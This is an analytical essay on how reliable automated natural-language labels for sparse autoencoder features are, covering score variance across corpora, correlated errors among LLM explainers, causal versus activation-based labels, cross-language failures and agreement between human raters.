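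The researchers conclude that a difference in scores measured on one corpus and one draw can't reliably be attributed to the design. That seems right for simulation, because the same Pythia dictionary's average score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws, while the three designs' averages ranged only from 0.60 to 0.76.

The percentages overstate the problem for detection. They are shares of the variance from these five sources only, since they add up to about 100% without counting the differences between features. More importantly, noise in individual features mostly cancels out in an average. If each score is off by 0.05, an average over 250 features is off by about 0.003. Only a shift that affects most features at once would distort the comparison, and the draws changed average detection by less than 0.02.

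The detection averages have a different weakness. They can evidently differ as much between two experiments on one dictionary as they do between designs. On Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 in the comparison of designs, and the other two designs averaged 0.62. In the explainer experiment, the same BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.62 with the same corpus and explainer.

### Corpus effects can be real

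Some of the variance between corpora is not error, because a feature that responds to plural words in mathematical text should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. One Pythia feature received labels about bacteria and infections on three of the corpora and a label about computer viruses on GitHub code. Both descriptions are probably right, and the feature's simulation score was fairly high on all four corpora (0.69 to 0.88).

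The team replies that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. But changing the corpus also changes the sample of texts, so even an unspecialized feature's score would vary from sampling noise. Separating this noise from the effect of the corpus would require several samples from each corpus.

Other cases are harder to excuse. The labels for one Apertus feature described headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on C4, passive constructions on Wikipedia, and comments in assembly code on GitHub. These have no obvious concept in common, yet each label had a detection score of 0.60 or 0.65. Each was tested only on texts from its own corpus, so a reader could not detect the conflict from the scores.

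### Similar wording and stable scores are different things

Scores can also vary when labels don't, so matching labels don't show that the scores are reliable. One Pythia feature received almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 each time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the label hardly changed, the texts used for scoring must have caused the variation in its simulation score.

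The researchers also measured how similar the labels were across whole experiments, using the cosine between numerical representations of the texts. The average similarity was 0.94 to 0.95 between wordings, 0.88 to 0.89 between draws, 0.84 to 0.85 between explainers and 0.82 to 0.84 between corpora. They describe all these values as high but give no baseline for labels of unrelated features. The four conflicting labels above had an average similarity of 0.81, so an average of 0.82 between corpora is compatible with labels that often mean different things.

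### Does the meaning of the label change?

Meaning is easiest to track when labels come from a fixed list. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) used such a list to label neurons in three image models. They resampled the collection of images 100 times, applied two automatic methods to each version, and recorded how often each neuron's most common label appeared.

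| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| NetDissect | 79% | 91% | 28% |

These figures are an upper limit on how often two runs would agree, because if a label appears in 67% of runs, fewer than 67% of pairs of runs will agree. Some of the differing labels may be near-synonyms, but when Yan and colleagues varied the number of images from 100 to 50,000, one neuron's labels included "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". NetDissect was the more stable method on two of the models and much the less stable on the third, so these results don't show which method would be more stable on a new model.

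They suggest publishing a set of labels for each neuron instead of one. The set is built by adding labels, most common first, until they cover, say, 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The bound holds if the right label is on the list and fits the neuron better than every other label by some margin. For SAE features with free-text labels, nobody can guarantee that the right label is on the list.

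For language models, the evidence is mostly individual examples. When Paulo and colleagues labeled one feature from its most strongly activating texts, the label described buffers that separate or protect things. When they used texts from the full range of activation strengths, the label also covered cushions, film or hobby "buffs" and the television character Buffy. This broader label had a detection score of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one. For another feature, the strongest texts produced the better label, which was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89. The full range produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

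*SAEExplainer* (2026) compares new labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about web development instructions, and the new label was about the programming language Dart. Another feature's label changed from third-person singular verbs to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the old labels did not activate either feature, but texts written to fit the new Dart label activated the Dart feature. These examples were chosen to advertise a new method, so they don't show how common such errors are. *FADE* (2025) reports that its regenerated labels clearly outscored Neuronpedia's, and that stronger explainers and more example texts produced better labels. Some changes between runs are therefore improvements, and never revising the first labels in a shared vocabulary would preserve avoidable mistakes.

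*DECODE* (2026) compares labels more systematically. It collects three independently generated labels for each feature, including one from a GPT model and one from Gemini, then splits them into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If a group contains phrases from only one explainer, the explainers differ on that point. For "plural nouns" and "plural nouns in mathematics", this could show agreement about plurals and disagreement about mathematics, which a single similarity score would not show. However, the labels also came from different input settings, so a disagreement may be due to the texts rather than the explainer.

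### When language models agree for the wrong reasons

Agreement between explainers is good evidence for a label only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two explainers each label 70% of features correctly. If their errors are independent and two wrong labels match only 10% of the time, 98% of the labels they agree on are correct. Now suppose they usually fail on the same features, so both are right on 65% and both are wrong on 25%. If their wrong labels match 80% of the time, only 76% of the labels they agree on are correct, which is only slightly better than the 70% for a single explainer.

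Studies of other tasks suggest that language models are often closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

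Majority voting among models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Using explainers from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share characteristics, and also between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. If this pattern holds for labeling, better explainers will agree more often, and it will be harder to notice when they agree on a wrong label.

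All of these tasks had a fixed set of answers. A free-text label can be wrong in many more ways, so two explainers that are both mistaken may agree less often. But explainers also share their evidence. If the ten texts that most strongly activate a general plural feature all come from mathematics papers, nearly any explainer will write "plural nouns in mathematics", and so would most people. Pathologists share teachers and textbooks too, but their training overlaps less than that of large language models, which have all learned from nearly the same text.

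The same concern applies to scorers. In the main setup of van der Ben and colleagues, Gemini Flash was the explainer, the paraphraser and the scorer. Having GPT-4o-mini write the paraphrases made little difference to detection (an ICC of 0.87 on Pythia) or simulation (0.80), but lowered purity from 0.65 to 0.46. They never changed the scorer, so a misreading that Gemini Flash repeats would count as stability. *C²R* (2026), which tests a new way of training SAEs, changed the scorer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, and the two sets of scores correlated above 0.81 for every training method. Both scorers come from OpenAI, so this comparison would not reveal any misreading they share.

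## Does a label that scores well say what the feature is?

Suppose every run of the labeling procedure gave a feature the label "plural nouns" with a detection score of 0.9. The label would be reliable but could still mislead people. Researchers mostly test labels against randomly chosen texts, and a high score on those texts doesn't show how the feature differs from similar ones, whether the label holds for other texts, or what the model does with the feature.

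Checks for these problems exist, and their cost can be compared with the price of labeling. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes an open labeling pipeline, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (about 0.1 cents per feature) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 0.6 cents per feature). Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

### One label for many features

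The 722 hand-labeled features that McCann analyzed have only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. McCann calls this descriptive collision, and uses entropy to measure how much it matters. Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722$, or 9.5, bits of information. If $n_\ell$ features have the label $\ell$, someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_\ell$ bits to find the right one. The average over all features is

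$$H(F \mid L) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{n_\ell}{722} \log_2 n_\ell$$

Knowing a feature's label still leaves, on average, about 30% of the 9.5 bits needed to identify the feature, equivalent to a choice among seven features. The label "Plural nouns", which applies to 101 features, accounts for 0.93 bits, about a third of this remaining uncertainty. A set of annotations without such a dominant label could give a much lower figure.

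A feature's detection score depends only on its own label and activations, so it doesn't measure collision and would stay the same if a hundred more features had the same label. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which measures how well a label separates a feature from its neighbors. "Plural nouns" might score 0.9 against random texts but barely above 0.5 against texts that activate other plural features. The score depends on which features count as neighbors. McCann suggests those with similar activations, labels or decoder vectors, but hasn't tested whether these choices rank labels the same way.

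Counting repeated labels takes almost no compute, although counting only exact matches misses pairs like "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs". A discrimination score should need about as many calls to the scorer as a detection score, and finding neighbors by decoder vector adds very little compute.

Arguably, most of this isn't a fault. Pathologists give the diagnosis "ductal carcinoma in situ" to thousands of patients, and it isn't meant to identify any one of them. A class name has to fit many cases to be useful for new ones. Serial numbers would score best on the entropy measure because each identifies a single feature, even though they don't describe what the features represent. The discrimination score avoids this problem because the scorer has to understand the label, but it could still reward incidental detail, such as "plural nouns, often in texts about algebra". The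 101 features also come from 18 layers and four kinds of component. If a model represents plurals in many places, repeating the label is correct, and McCann accepts that some collisions reflect this kind of redundancy. When two features in different layers are active on exactly the same texts, no description of those texts can distinguish the features.

On this view, label collisions are a problem only when someone uses the label to identify a single feature, as in a report that an experiment switched off "the plural-noun feature". Giving each feature a separate identifier would fix that. But a class name is useful only if the members of the class belong together, and the annotator's notes about algebra and multiple languages suggest that some of the 101 features may not. Running all 101 on the same texts, with plurals from several subjects and languages, would show whether "plural nouns"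 is one class or several. If it is several, discrimination scores would help decide where to split it.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label is too broad if it covers texts that don't activate the feature, and too narrow if it leaves out texts that do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured both errors for 300 GPT-2 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only 64% of the test phrases that fitted a label activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted its label. The simulation scores didn't predict which labels did better (their correlation with a combined measure of both errors was −0.1), but the study included only neurons with high scores, which would weaken any correlation.

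Huang and colleagues explain how a label that is too broad can still score well. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring procedure used five texts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones, so the mistake could only show up if a random text contained "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%. With 100 random texts, the chance would still be less than 10%, and even if the mistake showed up, the score would probably drop by only one point out of 100.

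The obvious remedy is to choose other texts that nearly fit the label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses sentences that don't activate the feature but resemble those that do. It reports that existing explanations tend to be too broad, and that this stricter test exposes biases in existing methods. For the label "plural nouns in mathematics", suitable sentences would include ones with singular nouns in mathematics and ones with plural nouns in a recipe. Finding them requires a similarity search over a corpus, which takes little compute, and scoring takes no more compute than before.

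Another approach is to have a language model write new texts that fit the label. *FADE*'s clarity score compares these with random texts from a corpus. If $P$ is the probability that a written text activates the feature more strongly than a random one, clarity is $|2P - 1|$, so it is 0 when the written texts do no better than chance and 1 when they always activate the feature more strongly. One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Its clarity was low because texts written about belts didn't reliably activate it. The label still did well on *FADE*'s two tests with natural texts, because the texts that activated the feature contained the word "belt".

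Texts written to match a label can't show that it is too narrow, because they stay within what it describes. Detecting that requires testing the label on texts that activate the feature weakly or moderately, as well as those that activate it most strongly. Purity scores can also reveal narrow labels. In *FADE*'s sample of features from Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the best simulation scores had slightly better clarity than average but worse purity. Keeping only the labels with the best simulation scores would have made narrow labels a bigger problem.

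These checks require a language model to judge whether a text expresses a concept, and its judgments, like those of pathologists, are least reliable in borderline cases. *FADE* compared GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o on a three-point scale. The smaller model matched 93% of the larger model's "not expressed" ratings and 79% of its "clearly expressed" ratings, but only 45% of its "partially expressed" ratings. *FADE* leaves the partial cases out of its scores, which makes the scores steadier but also removes borderline examples like "police", the cases a definition of "plural nouns" most needs to settle.

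Researchers can also revise a label when it fails a test. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, checks the results and proposes a better label. One feature's original label was about expressions of knowledge in texts on technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels all mentioned informal French, which was the main thing that activated the feature.

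That example is convincing, but the overall results are less so. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was ranked against up to four revisions. With four, a revision would come first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new prompts. At 24 prompts per label, five labels need 120 prompts per feature, so this method makes more sense for a few hundred important features than for a whole dictionary.

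### Labels that fail in another language

Most labeling pipelines use mainly English text, so a label like "Olympic athletes" may be accurate in English but unreliable in other languages. Serbian offers an unusually clean test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other without changing the words or their meaning.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) studied SAE features in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. For each sentence, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and a reworded Russian version, and whose published label described a topic or meaning. The table shows how often such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

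| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |

One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. Someone relying on a feature to detect deception or violent content could likewise miss it in a particular script, and the label would not show that gap.

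The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than it looks. Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian, which gives rewordings in those languages an advantage. Karne therefore describes the cross-language differences as upper bounds. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. However, Karne recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence. A feature for Olympic athletes could have been active on the word for "skier" and inactive by the end, and a monitor that reads every token would have detected it.

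Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same ratio between the alphabets in layer 53 (1.35 and 1.36). Karne takes this as a sign that the failure lies in the features rather than in either labeler. The ratios were almost certain to agree, because the labels only determined which features entered the test, and removing that filter hardly changed the results. Karne's conclusion still seems right. "Olympic athletes" is a fair description of what the feature detects, but it needs a list of the languages in which someone has tested it.

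Building the test set was the main expense. Having native speakers check six batches, at $125 to $200 each, would cost $750 to $1,200. The 3,600 texts can be reused for any number of features, and running them through a model costs little. The same approach would work for other differences that a label ignores, such as that between spoken and written style.

### Good scores for random features

A label can also correctly describe a feature that reflects nothing the model has learned, as in the GPT-2 with random weights that Gerasimov and colleagues used. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. The labels' fuzzing scores were often about as high for the random copies as for the trained models, though the gap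 was wider for the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell close to chance.

A random network still receives real text. It scrambles the tokens it reads, but in a consistent way, so an SAE can recover features like "the word 'however'". A label for such a feature is easy to write and predicts its activations well. The random copies' features did tend to be of this kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is

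$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on one token has a spread of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has a spread of 3 bits. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random copies. The researchers conclude that average scores can't show whether an SAE has found learned structure, but they don't claim that SAEs on trained models fail to find any.

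Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Labels for these features had a mean detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The restricted SAEs also did as well as ordinary ones (0.73 against 0.72) on a causal test of whether researchers can edit one fact, such as a city's country, without changing related facts.

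This result is less damaging to labels than it looks. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that training finds useful, so it isn't really random. The encoder, which controls the activations that the labels describe, was also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. With fully random decoder vectors, the causal score fell to about 0.6. So the standard scores do fall when the SAE can learn much less, but they hardly change when the decoder vectors have to stay close to their starting values, which should have mattered.

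The team's experiment with artificial data is more worrying, because the true features were known. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most common features.

A random baseline requires training another SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one A100 processor. Labeling and scoring 200 of its features would cost perhaps another dollar at EleutherAI's rates. The same baseline can be used for the whole dictionary. Measuring spread over tokens takes less computation because it uses activations that the labeling procedure has already recorded. Unlike a baseline, it also applies to individual features. But a low spread isn't always a bad sign, since a trained model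 may well have a useful feature for a single word.

### Labels that predict activation but not effect

All the checks described so far, apart from the fact-editing test, concern when a feature is active, but people who switch features off or amplify them need to know how that will change the output. Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons that GPT-4 had labeled, using prompts such as "The year after 2000 is". They took a neuron with a label about years, replaced its activation with the value it had for a different year, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They found little or no causal effect for the labeled neurons. This may come more from testing single neurons than from bad labels, because if a model spreads its information about years over many neurons, changing one of them will do little even if its label is right.

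Later work found that labels written from a feature's inputs often describe its effects poorly, even when those effects are clear. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that is active on words like "on" but mainly makes the model produce phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of". Paulo and colleagues mention a feature that promotes words about reputation but whose inputs have no simple description.

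Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore write labels from the output side. Their cheapest method estimates which tokens a feature makes more likely. It takes the feature's decoder vector $v_f$, normalizes it, and multiplies it by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token in its vocabulary:

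$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

An explainer then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest values in $w$. The method skips the computation between the feature's layer and the output, and it worked less well in early layers. A second method amplifies the feature on a few prompts and records which tokens gain most.

To test a label, the researchers amplified its feature while the model wrote a set of short texts. A judge then used the label to pick that set out of three, where the other two had been written with different features amplified. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with input-side labels and 55–57% with output-side labels. Input-side labels were better at predicting what activates a feature, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on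 both tests.

The two kinds of label can also differ greatly. One feature is active on sentences about business competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two labels for a sample of 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. They judged the labels similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output-side label was a more general version of the other, and in 13% the two had no clear relation.

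Even an output-side label assumes that the feature has roughly the same effect every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing how the model's output scores changed. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features that carry facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some common structure, but these effects usually spanned several directions. Features involved in operations such as copying mostly had effects with no simple pattern.

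Copying shows why. In one task, the prompt repeats a sequence of random words, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with this will promote "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in another, so a list of its promoted tokens would look like noise, although "repeats the word that followed last time" might describe it well. Hoang and colleagues selected the fact features for their causal effects and the copying features largely for being active during the task, so the comparison between the two groups isn't entirely fair. But it suggests that a label for an effect should come with a measure of how consistent the effect is.

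Labels for high-level behavior are the most likely to overstate what a feature represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested features that seemed to represent reasoning and found that they can instead reflect simpler patterns that tend to occur alongside it. Amplifying or suppressing these features barely changed the model's performance on the benchmarks. A label such as "careful step-by-step reasoning" could therefore get a high detection score even if the feature mostly responds to a few words typical of reasoning.

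Producing an output-side label takes one matrix multiplication or at most two runs of the model, but testing it takes more computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated 36 short texts per feature and had a judge compare them. Testing effects across a whole dictionary also produces false alarms. With 16,384 features and the usual 5% threshold, about 800 features with no effect would appear to have one. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes a procedure that limits the share of such false discoveries. It removes a feature from one text after another and lets the researcher stop at any point, which saves computation on clear cases. A feature that passes affects the output, but its label could still describe that effect wrongly, because the test doesn't involve the label.

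## Do human analysts agree with one another and with automated labels?

If two analysts would describe the same feature differently, an automated label that matches one of their descriptions isn't necessarily right. This matters because researchers often defend automated labels by showing that people agree with them.

Older studies couldn't measure how often that happens. In a 2024 comparison of two SAE designs, five people rated 150 features of one model and seven people rated 192 features of another, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each feature was interpretable. Multiplying the numbers of raters, layers and SAEs gives exactly 150 and 192 ratings, so each feature had only one rater. Everyone rated features from both designs, which kept a strict rater from distorting the comparison, but we can't tell whether a second rater would have given the same answers. Marks and colleagues,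 whose project produced the "plural nouns" labels, also used crowdworkers, who tended to name topics and miss grammar.

Several papers from 2026 include a small check on human judgment, but people judged different things across them. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that interprets features. *C²R* and *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used people to check a language model's judgments. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the parts of a neural network. For *DECODE*, experts diagnosed what was wrong with automated labels.

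| Study | What people judged | People | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Plausibility of an interpretation (1–5) | 2 | 40 features | Quadratic-weighted kappa 0.841 |
| Liu and colleagues | Type of relation (3 options) | 2 | 40 features | Kappa 0.576 |
| *C²R* | Whether a text activates the feature | 3 | 30 features, 15 texts each | 97.3% match with GPT-5-mini |
| Zeng and colleagues | Clarity of the feature's pattern (1–5) | Not stated | 100 features | 91% identical to GPT-4o |
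| *DECODE* | Diagnosis (5 options) | 3 | 33 features with more than one expert | Kappa 0.481–0.663 |
| Chouman and colleagues | Quality of a system's answers (1–5) | 9 per system | 315 and 297 assessments | Fleiss' kappa −0.02 and −0.01 |

### Judging an interpretation that already exists

The agent that Liu and colleagues tested describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model produce, and how the two are connected. Two researchers experienced with SAEs rated how plausible the connection was, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a pass, they made the same decision on 92.5% of the features, with an unweighted kappa of 0.826.

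The sample probably raised kappa, because it deliberately covered features with low, middle and high scores from the system's own judge, and kappa rises when quality varies more widely. The sampled features may also have been easier to judge than average. The system's judge made the same pass-or-fail decision as the two researchers on 95% and 92.5% of the 40 features, but a second language model agreed with that judge on only 80.4% of the full set of 250.

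The researchers agreed less on how the two ends of a feature were related. They could choose "equivalent" (the same concept at both ends), "shift" (two different concepts with a clear link) or "break" (no clear link). In the paper's examples, a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone" is equivalent, while one that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai" is a shift. The difference between these is not obvious, and the researchers chose different options for 12 of the 40 features.

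In at least nine of those 12 disagreements, the same researcher chose a particular category and the other did not. An observed agreement of 70% and a kappa of 0.576 imply an expected agreement of about 0.29. With three categories, expected agreement can fall below one third only if the two people used the categories at different rates. Here, one researcher must have used some category for at least nine more features than the other did. This looks like a difference in thresholds, which a sharper definition might reduce. It also makes one of the paper's main results less certain, namely that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions have different meanings at the two ends.

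Both researchers also rated how well the description of the inputs fitted the feature, the study's closest equivalent to judging an ordinary label. The published agreement figures don't include those ratings.

### Predicting activations and scoring clarity

In *C²R*, three annotators each read 15 texts that activated a feature, summarized the pattern in one sentence, and used that summary to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. Each made 450 predictions across the same 30 features. The three annotators' predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time.

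The paper compares the three annotators only with GPT-5-mini, but its figures also limit how often they could have disagreed with one another. The three differed from GPT-5-mini on about 10, 15 and 11 texts. Each prediction is a yes or a no, so two annotators can disagree on a text only if one of them differed from GPT-5-mini. Any two annotators therefore agreed on at least 94% of the texts. If about a third of the texts activated the feature, as in the paper's printed example, their kappa was at least 0.87.

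The agreement is high, but the task is easy when most of the inactive texts have nothing to do with the feature. Comparing the annotators' sentences would show whether they had the same concept in mind, but the paper doesn't do this.

The scores calculated from these predictions agreed less well, with an average correlation of 0.74 between people and GPT-5-mini. This is consistent with the 97.3% because most features scored close to the maximum, so one or two different predictions could noticeably change a feature's rank. A language model can therefore replace a person in making these predictions and still rank individual features differently.

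Zeng and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o to score how consistent a feature's activating texts were. Under their unusually concrete rubric, a feature gets 5 if a clear pattern has no exceptions and 4 if it has one or two. The human score matched GPT-4o's for 91 of 100 features, differed by one point for seven and differed by two points for two. Because scores in the paper average above 4, many of these matches would occur by chance, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would probably still be around 0.8. The paper doesn't report how many people did the scoring, how often they agreed with one another, or whether they could see GPT-4o's scores.

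People and GPT-4o also sorted the features into four types, such as features tied to one word and features for a concept that different words can express. The paper compares only the totals for each type. For example, people put 42% of features in the concept group and GPT-4o put 38% there. With these totals, people and GPT-4o could have agreed on anywhere from 0% to 94% of individual features. Random sorting at the same rates would give 31% agreement.

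### Nine evaluators and a kappa of zero

In a study by Chouman and colleagues, evaluators held five-turn conversations with a system that explains the parts of an image model, and rated its answers on seven qualities, including usefulness, coherence and trustworthiness. Two evaluators gave an answer the same rating 32% of the time, which is no better than chance, so the reported kappas are near zero. These kappas are not evidence about feature labels, because the evaluators were rating the system's answers.

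The researchers argue that agreement was better than this suggests, because 78% of pairs of ratings on one system and 76% on the other were within one point. But chance alone could produce similar figures. If 35% of ratings were 5, 40% were 4, 17% were 3, 6% were 2 and 2% were 1, the average would be 4.0, as in the study. Two people who picked ratings at random with these frequencies would match exactly 32% of the time and come within one point 75% of the time.

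They also attribute the low kappas to experts being consistently stricter than beginners. The experts did give lower ratings, averaging 3.76 against the beginners' 4.17 on the first system and 3.75 against 4.40 on the second. But more than a fifth of all pairs of ratings were at least two points apart, and average gaps of about half a point can't explain many of those. If the three levels of expertise were equally represented, the gaps account for at most about 6% of the squared differences between evaluators on the first system and 12% on the second.

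Kendall's W, which measures whether evaluators put things in the same order, was also low. It was 0.26 for one system and 0.08 for the other, where 1 would mean that all the evaluators ranked the seven qualities identically. Because only the order matters, an evaluator who gives lower scores overall doesn't reduce it.

A narrow range of quality more likely explains part of the low reliability, since reliability coefficients fall when the items are similar. The evaluators often gave clearly different ratings to the same answer, so this isn't the prevalence paradox, in which raw agreement is high. Questions like whether a user can trust an explanation depend much more on personal taste than a rubric that counts exceptions does.

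### Three experts diagnose 16,384 features

*DECODE* comes closest to the way pathologists work. Three interpretability researchers, with one to three years of experience in the field, examined features from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary and gave each one of five diagnoses:

- **Well explained:** the automated labels describe the pattern in the activating texts.
- **Missed syntax:** the labels miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
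- **Missed context:** the labels miss a shared topic or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the activating texts have no coherent pattern.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two features divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but a different feature responded to "state".

Each expert worked for about two hours. A classifier trained on each expert's diagnoses then diagnosed the rest of the dictionary. In the table, the first number is how many the expert diagnosed by hand, and the number in brackets is the final total.

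| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 41 (8,403) | 40 (7,567) | 61 (7,319) |
| Noisy activation | 16 (7,123) | 20 (7,369) | 25 (7,613) |
| Missed syntax | 3 (70) | 6 (1,187) | 4 (820) |
| Missed context | 2 (731) | 3 (243) | 2 (590) |
| Incoherent splitting | 26 (57) | 16 (18) | 14 (42) |

The largest apparent disagreement is over missed syntax, with totals of 70 and 1,187 features. The classifiers produced this gap from a small difference in the experts' own labels, three diagnoses by one expert and six by another. Conversely, the similar totals for noisy activation don't show that the experts would have picked the same features.

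The kappas of 0.481 to 0.663 are more informative but imprecise. The published counts imply that each pair of experts diagnosed only 16, 18 or 25 of the same features by hand. If the kappas come from these features, each has a margin of error of about ±0.3. The system also directed the experts toward ambiguous features for part of the session, so agreement on ordinary features might be higher.

Most disagreements between experts arose because one was stricter than another in deciding whether a feature was well explained or noisy. Pathologists also disagree because they set different thresholds. All three experts found it hardest to say why a label had failed, and one remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than meanings. Crowdworkers had also overlooked grammatical patterns two years earlier.

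Human judgment and automated scores differed most on noisy features. The researchers built a reference set of 233 features and tested a rule that assigned diagnoses from automated measures alone. The rule correctly classified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% as well explained. Experts recognized 67% to 87% of the noisy features, depending on the session. So a label can score well enough to pass even when people see no pattern in the texts.

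Results on the same reference set suggest that pooling experts helped mainly by increasing the number of features that someone had examined. The team used macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each of the five diagnoses and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. Diagnoses made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' diagnoses scored 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts gave 0.62, no better than the diagnoses each expert made by hand. Majority voting changed 21 diagnoses, for a net gain of nine correct ones.

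### When the machine's label comes first

The three experts used the automated labels in different ways. Experts 1 and 3 read the activating texts, formed their own hypothesis, and then looked at phrases the explainers agreed on. Expert 2 read those phrases first. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". Expert 2 searched the texts for it, found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert later looked more closely, noticed expressions such as "citation omitted" and decided that the labels had been right. Expert 2 reversed two other rejections in the same way.

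*DECODE* describes this as anchoring, where the first information a person sees influences their judgment too much. The explanation is plausible, since someone looking for the word "missing" may well overlook "omitted". But the evidence comes from one person, who chose that order, and nobody tested the effect by randomizing the order.

The study could also detect only one kind of anchoring. Only features whose labels the expert rejected went on to a further stage, where the expert saw them again. If an expert accepted a wrong label because the explainers had suggested it, the procedure would not have revealed the mistake. This is arguably the more worrying error, because it makes people appear to confirm automated labels.

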